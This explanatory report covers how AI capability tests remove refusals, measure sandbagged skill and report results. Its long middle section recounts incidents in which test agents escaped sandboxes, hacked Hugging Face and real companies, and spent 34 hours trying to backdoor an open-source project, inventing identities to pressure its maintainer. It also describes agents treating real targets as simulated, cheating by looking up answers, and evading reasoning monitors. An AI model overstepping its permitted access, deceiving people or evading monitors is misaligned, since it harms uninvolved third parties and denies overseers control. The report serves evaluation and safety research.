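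An evaluator who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so the model can be tested without a jailbreak. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of training, one to remove refusals and one to make the model as dangerous as OpenAI could make it.

The anti-refusal stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. Testing this version comes close to measuring the original model's underlying capability.

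The team then imitated an attacker who has technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. For biology, they trained the model on expert material and rewarded good use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 CTFs and held back a set of professional-level ones for the final test.

The effect of bypassing refusals depended on whether they had been hiding a capability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a test of written answers about biological threats because it always refused. After the full biology training, it beat the expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browser.

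In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, so removing refusals couldn't improve its scores. Training raised its score on professional CTFs by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of the cyber ranges without hints. The team also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points. Most of the failures they saw came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

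Testing the anti-refusal version estimates what the model can already do, while testing the fully trained version estimates what a skilled attacker could turn it into. The second estimate is essential for an open-weight model because anyone can train the model further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to consider malicious fine-tuning. For a closed model, that second estimate matters mainly if someone steals the weights.

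*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats OpenAI's finding that the maliciously trained versions of gpt-oss stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability. That finding covers only the training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and others can improve on them.

The study also shows that using different bypasses for different models can make a comparison unfair. The rival open-weight models also refused the written biology test. OpenAI's team used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from them, but retrained gpt-oss. Any jailbreak tax would have lowered only the rivals' scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities by not retraining them. Their comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, was fairer because both received the same anti-refusal training. The two did about equally well in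 biology, although gpt-oss had learned from half as much biology-related data.

### The safety gap

FAR.AI has developed a way to measure how much capability refusals hide in open-weight models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiply two rates:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The safety gap is the increase in accuracy multiplied by compliance when the evaluator removes the safeguards. Accuracy is the model's score on harmless multiple-choice questions about topics related to weapons and hacking. The software picks the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would have written a refusal. Compliance is measured on a separate set of open-ended harmful requests. The team removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers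 or by editing its weights to suppress refusal. Editing lowered the quality of the model's answers to harmless questions less than fine-tuning did.

The safety gap widened with model size in both families tested, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, reports that among Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the larger ones had more chemistry knowledge. Removing their safeguards preserved or increased that knowledge and made them far more likely to answer dangerous questions.

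A larger model can show a wider gap because it is more accurate, even if its safeguards are no weaker. If accuracy stays at *a* while compliance rises from *c*₀ to *c*₁, the gap is *a* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀). Suppose compliance rises from 10% to 90% in two models, one with 40% accuracy and the other with 80%. The gap is 32 points for the first and 64 for the second, even though their safeguards were equally easy to remove. Accuracy and compliance both seem to have contributed to the wider gap in the larger Llama models, since FAR.AI also reports that compliance rose more in those models.

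The product is only a rough estimate. It combines results from two different sets of questions, so it can't show whether the model's answers to the harmful requests were correct. The models also date from 2024, so the measured gaps are weak evidence about current systems. But reading the answer probabilities is a good way to test a model's knowledge without jailbreaking it. The method requires access to those probabilities and questions with fixed answers, and it couldn't show whether an agent can break into a network.

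### Revealing a skill or teaching it

If a model succeeds after fine-tuning, the evaluator has to decide whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. Researchers have studied this with models they trained to hide something.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought out the skill without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow area. A few examples from one area probably couldn't teach a broad skill from scratch, so this is good evidence that light fine-tuning mostly reveals skills the model already has. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the answers, also often worked but was less reliable. However, password-locked models may be easier cases than a model that hides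 a skill for its own reasons, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

Methods that don't change a model's weights may reveal less of what it can do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that a simple method without demonstrations or training recovered only part of the hidden skill. An evaluator who can only prompt the model should therefore be more cautious about a low score.

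Heavier training, such as the biology stage for gpt-oss, is harder to interpret because it could both remove refusals and teach the skill being measured. One check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill. The check is imperfect because a more capable model may learn faster from the same material.

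### What a success or a failure shows

An evaluator can learn much more from a success after a bypass than from a failure. A jailbreak doesn't usually contain the knowledge needed to break into a server, so a jailbroken model that breaks into one must have had the skill. A failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the jailbreak impaired its performance, or that the model was still underperforming without openly refusing.

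Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain task. If it can, it succeeds in 80% of normal runs, but in only 48% of runs under a jailbreak that reduces its success rate by 40%. If it can't, it succeeds by luck 2% of the time, with or without the jailbreak. After one success under the jailbreak, the probability that the model has the skill rises to 96%. After one failure, it falls only to 35%. If the model had been willing to try without the jailbreak, one failure would have lowered the probability to 17%.

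Three failures would bring the probability down to 13% if they were independent, but failures under the same jailbreak usually aren't. If the jailbreak makes the model misread the task, it may do so every time, and repeated runs will add little. Trying a different type of bypass would be more useful.

Successes also need checking, because the model may have guessed a multiple-choice answer or found a solution online. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their CTFs for this reason. If the bypass involved training on similar tasks, a success shows only what the model can do after that training.

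### A control test

An evaluator can check whether the bypass caused a failure by running the model on harmless tasks of equal difficulty, with and without the bypass. For a hacking test, these might involve debugging unfamiliar software or tracing a fault through a small network. They should use the same tools as the dangerous tasks and take about as many steps. A quiz would be a poor control for a cyber range, since Opus 4.6 lost far more performance on agentic tasks than on question answering.

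If the model does as well on harmless tasks with the bypass as without it, the bypass probably didn't cause its failures on the dangerous ones. The model may lack the skill, though it could also be holding back only when the task is dangerous. If its score on the harmless tasks drops sharply with the bypass, the evaluator shouldn't treat the failures on the dangerous tasks as evidence of inability.

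The control can also provide a rough correction. Suppose the model solves 80% of the harmless tasks normally and 60% with the jailbreak, and 30% of the dangerous tasks with the jailbreak. The jailbreak lowers the harmless score by a quarter, so the estimate for the dangerous tasks without that loss is 30% ÷ 0.75, or 40%. This assumes that the jailbreak lowers both scores by the same proportion, which nobody can check while the model refuses the dangerous tasks. The correction also can't raise a score of zero.

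The corrected 40% is an estimate of underlying capability. An attacker who relied on the same jailbreak would still get 30%, so the uncorrected figure is better for estimating misuse of the released product. But the evaluator shouldn't assume that attackers will use this jailbreak, because they can look for one that reduces performance less.

For the control to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 80 separate tasks in each condition. Detecting a tax as small as Opus 4.6's average of 7.7% would take roughly 700. Running the same tasks in both conditions would lower these numbers, but a cyber evaluation with a handful of ranges could still detect only a very large loss.

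Evaluators who can get a helpful-only model can instead run it directly on the dangerous tasks, with and without the jailbreak, as Zhu and colleagues did with their research agent. This is better because they don't have to match the difficulty of two sets of tasks, though the jailbreak might affect the released model differently.

If the bypass involved retraining, the evaluator has to use the control to check for gains as well as losses. A higher score on harmless hacking-related tasks would suggest that the training taught the model something. The evaluator also has to keep these tasks out of the training data. For example, OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss included GPQA's biology questions, so a good GPQA score afterwards couldn't show that the model's general ability was unchanged.

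## Whether tests with refusals removed can be run safely

An agent willing to attack a practice network can also attack a real network if it has access to one. In July and August 2026, AI developers and AISI disclosed several cyber tests in which agents with their safeguards switched off had acted against real systems and people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI had been running both models on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

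OpenAI said that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". This partly meant that OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work. OpenAI's technical report adds that the models lacked the system prompts and automatic reviews used in its products. The announcement doesn't specify whether OpenAI had also weakened the models' trained refusals. It may well have, because the ordinary version of Sol refuses most advanced offensive requests even without the outer filters.

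The agents escaped their isolated environment onto the internet, where they looked for the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

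OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by ExploitGym agents on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The activity that led to the break-in started the next day, and OpenAI didn't detect it until 19 July.

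After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and placed strict controls on its research infrastructure, accepting that these would slow research. Its longer-term plan includes regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, more alignment training and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

Despite these measures, another research model briefly got limited internet access in September, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed training and internal use on 1 October but barred internet access for frontier-model training. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised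 activity tied to its agents, though Singh doesn't report how much of it came from capability tests.

### The incident at AISI

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' classifiers off, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them over 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

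In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent had wrongly inferred that the project was connected to the exercise. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped every run within about an hour.

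The counts of 17 and 2 actions aren't a fair comparison of the two models. The Hacker News notes that AISI hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions. The actions also weren't independent. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent, and an agent in one run left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, Sol also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

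AISI's public account lists four contributing factors:

- The agents kept pursuing the goal after the intended routes had failed.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules.
- The internet was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.
- AISI hadn't told the agents to limit what they did online or to avoid deceiving people.

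According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI's technical report lists disabled safeguards as one of five possible factors in the agents' unprompted attacks. The prompt partly defined the scope by naming the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. The faulty prompt can't explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

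### Incidents at an outside contractor

On 4 August OpenAI disclosed another incident, at its testing partner Irregular. Irregular told the models in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment and they could reach the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

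Anthropic has reported four similar incidents in tests built by a single outside partner. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies Irregular as the firm involved in the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a third, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

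In July, Anthropic described these as mainly operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. Anthropic revised that account in September, and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, because that let them continue the task. When the company showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system.

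### Whether missing refusals caused the behaviour

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* points out that the incidents had two things in common: the models were taking hacking tests, and someone had deliberately turned off the safeguards against hacking. This is weak evidence that the missing safeguards caused the behaviour, because the same is true of many cyber evaluations in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic says it is standard to run such evaluations without cyber safeguards, so their absence clearly isn't enough to produce the behaviour. (The six runs don't give a reliable rate, because the search missed some transcripts and many of the agents may never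 have tried to go online.)

It also matters how the evaluator removed the refusals. Reducing refusal training changes the model and could make it more willing to cause harm outside the task, whereas switching off a classifier only removes something that might have blocked the model's actions. AISI describes switching off only the classifiers. Mythos 5 still had its alignment training, which was partly why AISI hadn't thought it necessary to forbid social engineering. The AISI incident is therefore evidence that a model can behave this way without anyone weakening its training for the test. But Anthropic sells Mythos 5 for cybersecurity work, so its usual training may already allow more hacking than a general product's would. The Hugging Face incident is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have removed refusals in both ways.

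The best way to settle the question would be to give the same model the same task many times, with safeguards on and off. No one seems to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which checked after the fact and found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI likewise claims that its products' guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe.

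These checks suggest that safeguards would have interrupted the attacks, but not that removing them gave the models a tendency to attack. The checks may also provide little evidence about whether the safeguards can distinguish a real target from a practice one. Fable 5 refused every run on Cybench, apparently because of a filter, so its classifiers might have blocked these exercises at the start, which would have prevented both the incidents and the capability test.

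Comparisons between models suggest that training matters a great deal. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the misconfigured CTF, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also restarted models from one point in the transcript of the attack on the open-source project. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those runs, and three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The models would probably behave more alike if missing safeguards were the main cause. The 83% figure isn't the chance that a fresh run would end in an attack, because the agent was already well into the task when the runs restarted.

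According to OpenAI's account, an agent in training in May had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't reach the files it needed, and it tried to get around the block on internet access. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so it had no hacking request to refuse. Other agents in training later shared messages and went online without permission, and the prototype behind most of the July break-in had trained during that period. It may have learned then that breaking out was a useful way to finish a task.

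Clearer instructions would probably have helped with some models. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that Mythos 5's attack rate didn't fall even when AISI repeatedly edited its summary of the task to explain that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. An explicit order to leave the person alone might have worked better than these facts about the target. In Anthropic's experiments on the malicious package, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

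The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that a target relies on.

OpenAI's alignment tests found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, because a model can improve on average across many situations and still get worse in one, and the situation that matters here is a long hacking exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

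The most plausible explanation is that training produced agents that keep going when a task seems impossible, and that internet access let them do so in ways that harmed other people. Unclear limits made this more likely for at least one model. Switching off the classifiers removed a barrier that would probably have stopped the agents, so an evaluator who leaves them off needs another barrier to replace them.

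### Testing without the internet

Besides requiring a justification for internet access, AISI said after the incident that it would build finer network controls into its ranges, monitor runs in real time and check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It has since chosen to run its evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

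Isolating the agent makes the tests less realistic, because it can't fetch a missing program or look up a recently published security flaw. If it fails, the reason may be that it lacked something any criminal could have downloaded. The size of this effect in cyber tests is unknown, but it could be large, because OpenAI credited a web browser with part of the improvement in its biology tests of gpt-oss.

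Successes in isolated tests are still convincing evidence of capability. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range with the internet off, and it would presumably have done no worse with more resources. Isolation also makes some successes more trustworthy, because an agent without internet access can't look up the answers. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that steals the solution to an exercise has shown some hacking skill, but not the skill the exercise was meant to measure.

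Evaluators could restore some of the lost realism by keeping local copies of common tools, manuals and vulnerability databases inside the test environment. They could also simulate the websites an attacker would use. This would be a lot of work, since the Zero Energy network alone took five months to build. Any service that brings in material from outside also needs careful security, because OpenAI's agents had only a limited connection for installing software and still got out of the test environment.

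### Stronger containment or fewer test sites

One response to the incidents is to build containment that could hold a skilled attacker, since the evaluator is testing whether the model is one. OpenAI now tries to guard against severe cyber harm during development, both from malicious people using the model and from the model acting without authorisation.

Anthropic requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to use isolated systems with no internet access by default, check that the systems are secure before testing, and watch the models throughout, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. ITPro adds that testers must first have the model look for flaws in the environment, under close human supervision, and confirm whether each task is possible. Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 altered a real website's database during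 a misconfigured test, says it will require independent checks that environments are isolated and will keep real companies' names out of its scenarios.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. This approach is promising because it doesn't depend on whether the model is allowed to hack, so the evaluator can switch off the classifier that blocks attacks on the practice network and keep the one that blocks attempts to leave it.

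Monitors can fail too. Some that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when OpenAI instructed them to. It's safer to also watch what an agent does and where its traffic goes. Someone also has to act on the alerts. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the run continued.

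Another response is that some of these tests should happen only at a few secure sites. Kumari reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter that partly supports this. They call for industry-wide containment standards, independent oversight and a registry of serious incidents, and argue that developers should at first isolate frontier models from external networks. They also doubt that voluntary commitments will be enough. Every additional evaluator has another environment to secure, and mistakes at a single contractor affected tests for three developers. Limiting the number of sites would make them easier to inspect.

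It is hard to decide who should be allowed to run these tests. OpenAI and AISI would have been obvious candidates in June 2026, but both had serious incidents in July. Restricting the tests to developers and a few governments would also give outside evaluators even less opportunity to check those groups' claims. It would be better to allow the tests at any site whose containment has withstood a serious attempt to break it, ideally by the model that will be tested there.

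The standard should also depend on the test. A model that answers written biology questions without tools can't break into anything, so many organisations could run that test safely, provided they protect the answers. A frontier agent that spends days looking for unknown software flaws needs much stronger containment. Few sites could currently show they have it, given that METR and Redwood were still finding vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system in October. Evaluators without such a site could design the tasks, have an approved site run them, and ask for the full logs.

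## What a report must say for results to be comparable

Most people who read about a capability test can't rerun it, because they have neither the unsafeguarded model nor a secure place to run it. They have to rely on what the evaluator publishes, and a success rate alone isn't enough to compare the result with anyone else's.

### Results with and without safeguards

In 2025 Bowen and colleagues proposed that developers publish two sets of results for every frontier model. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a version that refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests the version with its refusal training and filters. "Mitigations" are what this report calls safeguards. Developers may have to build the first version specially, because they may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time.

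They argue that a release decision depends on both results:

| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to sell, and even to release openly | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe to sell with restricted access, but not to release openly | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

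Someone with only the pre-mitigation result knows which row the model belongs in, and someone with only the post-mitigation result knows the column.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

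| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks like GPT-4o when judged only on accuracy and like Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged only on compliance. If a regulator considered accuracy above 60% too dangerous, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, o1 might be safe to sell through an interface, and the other two might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit were 80%, all four might be safe to release. Bowen and colleagues offer both limits only as illustrations.

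The compliance figures are imprecise because they come from only 39 requests. A rate of 10–15% means four to six answers, and the 95% confidence interval for five answers is roughly 5% to 27%. GPT-4o probably did comply more than the other three models, but the sample is too small to show whether those three differed from each other.

Mildly worded questions may no longer work as a shortcut either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. To report accuracy for such a model, an evaluator would need a version with the safeguards off.

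Publishing results for both the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions also helps readers notice when the unsafeguarded version is defective. OpenAI reported two chemical and biological tests in which the safeguarded o1 scored higher than the pre-mitigation version. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that training a model to be helpful-only may degrade its performance. If OpenAI had published only the pre-mitigation scores, it would have understated what o1 could do, and outside readers would have had no way to tell.

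When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers, few had published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google tested only the safeguarded Gemini 1.5 and reported that it refused more often than earlier models, but didn't say how often. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version of its models, but didn't define the term or publish results for the safeguarded ones. Meta's public account of its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was one sentence. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no details of either kind of test.

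Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's capability before mitigations, its refusals after them, and how well the mitigations resist jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning.

### Objections to publishing both

For a single release decision, a developer can reasonably object that it needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon even with its safeguards removed, it is safe whether or not it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal test is still useful for planning, since the next model may be dangerous and have similar safeguards. But a developer that relies on one argument per model will publish different measurements for different models, and nobody will be able to compare them.

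Another objection to publishing raw capability scores is that criminals could use a high score on one type of attack to choose which model to jailbreak or steal, and competitors could learn what is achievable. Bowen and colleagues would let developers publish only whether a model crossed each threshold. Developers would give the full results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent third party could see the sensitive details and vouch for them in the published report.

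This objection is much stronger for methods than for scores, because an attacker can directly use a working jailbreak but not a benchmark score. Developers also publish cyber scores when they want customers to see them. OpenAI published GPT-6 Cyber's score on ExploitGym when it launched the model in November 2026, so it would struggle to argue that adding a refusal count was too dangerous.

Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold also makes it impossible to follow a trend. If two successive models are both "below the threshold", a reader can't tell whether the second is only slightly more capable than the first or close to crossing it.

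### What the standards require

STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and judges how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. Most criteria have a minimum level and a stricter level for full credit. Three of them bear directly on refusals:

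- **Model version.** The developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had all of its safeguards or a reduced set. For full credit, a developer that tested only a different version must estimate how its capability differs from the released model's.
- **Safeguards.** The developer must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether anyone tried to bypass them. For full credit, it must also describe how rigorous those attempts were, for instance in hours, or explain why it made none. Where refusals affected the results, it should disclose the extent, for example as the number of questions refused.
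- **Elicitation.** The developer must list its methods, including prompts, tools and how it sampled answers. For full credit, it must describe them in detail and give limits on computing time or answer length.

A separate criterion requires the developer to publish results from any major variations in test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or to state that it ran none.

McCaslin and colleagues include invented passages as examples of good reporting. In one, a red team spends 240 person-hours developing bypasses for use across all the tests, then another 12 on one test with a high refusal rate. Two figures like these would be enough for a reader to compare the team's effort with that of a particular kind of attacker, which is the hard part of interpreting a failed bypass.

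STREAM is still too lenient about refusals. A developer can meet its minimum requirement on safeguards without counting refusals. No criterion specifically covers how refused questions enter the score, although a general requirement to explain unobvious scoring details probably should. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. A cyber version would also have to cover whether the evaluator counted refusals per exchange or per run, and the account's access level, since verification can change what a hosted model will attempt.

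*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports published that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No developer fully described its elicitation or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might have graded some criteria differently. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

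A seemingly small choice in test format can hide a trend. OpenAI asked models to pick a single correct answer on a virology test and reported 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1, which suggests no progress. When the test's designers required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If test format can hide that much progress, a change in which questions a model refuses can too.

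The legal texts that Bowen and colleagues reviewed were less specific than STREAM. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but not to publish results with and without safeguards. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice required a model report to compare the assessed risk with and without safeguards. This is a weaker duty than publishing both scores, because a developer could meet it by describing its judgment in a paragraph, without reporting how often the model refused. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets regulators evaluate a model themselves, through its interface or if necessary its source code, so they could check the developer's comparison.

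### Checking recent results

Readers can compare a cyber result with others only if the report states the version tested, the safeguards active during the test, the number of refusals, the rule for scoring them, and the circumvention budget. These facts are most useful next to the headline result, since that is what other people quote.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, summarises its cyber results in one paragraph. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives the main results for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised security testing. The table shows which of the five facts each summary gives.

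| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Model name only | Model name only |
| Safeguards active | Describes the released safeguards, not those on during the tests | Given for one test, but not for ExploitGym |
| Refusals counted | No | Mentions that Astra refused some tasks, but not how many |
| Scoring rule | No | One comparison covers tasks that Astra attempted |
| Circumvention budget | No, though it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | No |

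In its cyber paragraph, Anthropic ranks Opus 5.5 level with or above Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card. That ranking could reflect skill, willingness or both. Elsewhere in the same summary, Anthropic says it used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, and that it tested agent behaviour without the extra safeguards it applies in production. A similar phrase in the cyber paragraph would have answered the most important question, which is whether refusals affected the ranking.

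OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. Looking at the tasks Astra attempted is a good way to compare a willing model with a less willing one. Both models face the same tasks, so the advantage can't come entirely from Astra's refusals. But these tasks are only part of the test, and without a count the reader doesn't know how large that part is.

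GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Refusals probably don't explain this gap, because the older model completed 95% of advanced offensive requests in OpenAI's own measurements. If it refused 5% of ExploitGym tasks and would have solved them all, its score would still have been only about 37%. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack a service outside its permitted scope. The model avoided the service in 99.93% of tests without its deployment safety instructions and in 100% with them. Because OpenAI reported both figures, readers can see that the instructions made little difference in that test.

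A model's name isn't enough to identify the version. OpenAI adjusted what the GPT-6.2 models refuse, according to their system card, which Zvi quotes. A refusal rate measured before that change would describe a version that customers never received, even though the name stayed the same.

### When a score belongs to two models

Some products pass a blocked request to an older model. For example, requests blocked on Fable 5 could go to Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback was optional through the API but automatic in Anthropic's own apps when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

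If *f* is the share of tasks that go to the older model, *a* is the newer model's success rate on the tasks it keeps, and *b* is the older model's success rate on the rest, the published score is

score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch with the fallback on. The company's Intelligence Index combines tests of general ability, such as science questions and coding. Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9. About 8% of the tasks involved the fallback, and most of those were science questions. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on Artificial Analysis' test of office work.

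Readers can still learn something about the newer model from these blended scores. Of the 53% reported for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 itself must have earned between 44 and 53 points. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole exam, so if it did equally well on the rerouted questions, it contributed about 4 points. Fable 5 would then have scored about 49% with refusals counted as failures, still ahead of Opus 4.8. Readers can make this estimate only because Artificial Analysis published the fallback rate.

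Artificial Analysis also labels its entries, and in a later ranking it listed the model as "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback, 60)". But its general rule for blocked questions is different. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, testers retry a failed question up to 30 times and then review it by hand. If every available interface to a closed model blocks the question, the model's score may fall. One model can therefore lose a point for a blocked question while another gets credit for its predecessor's answer. Artificial Analysis considers the effect of blocked questions too small to matter, which may be true for its general index but wouldn't be for a hacking benchmark.

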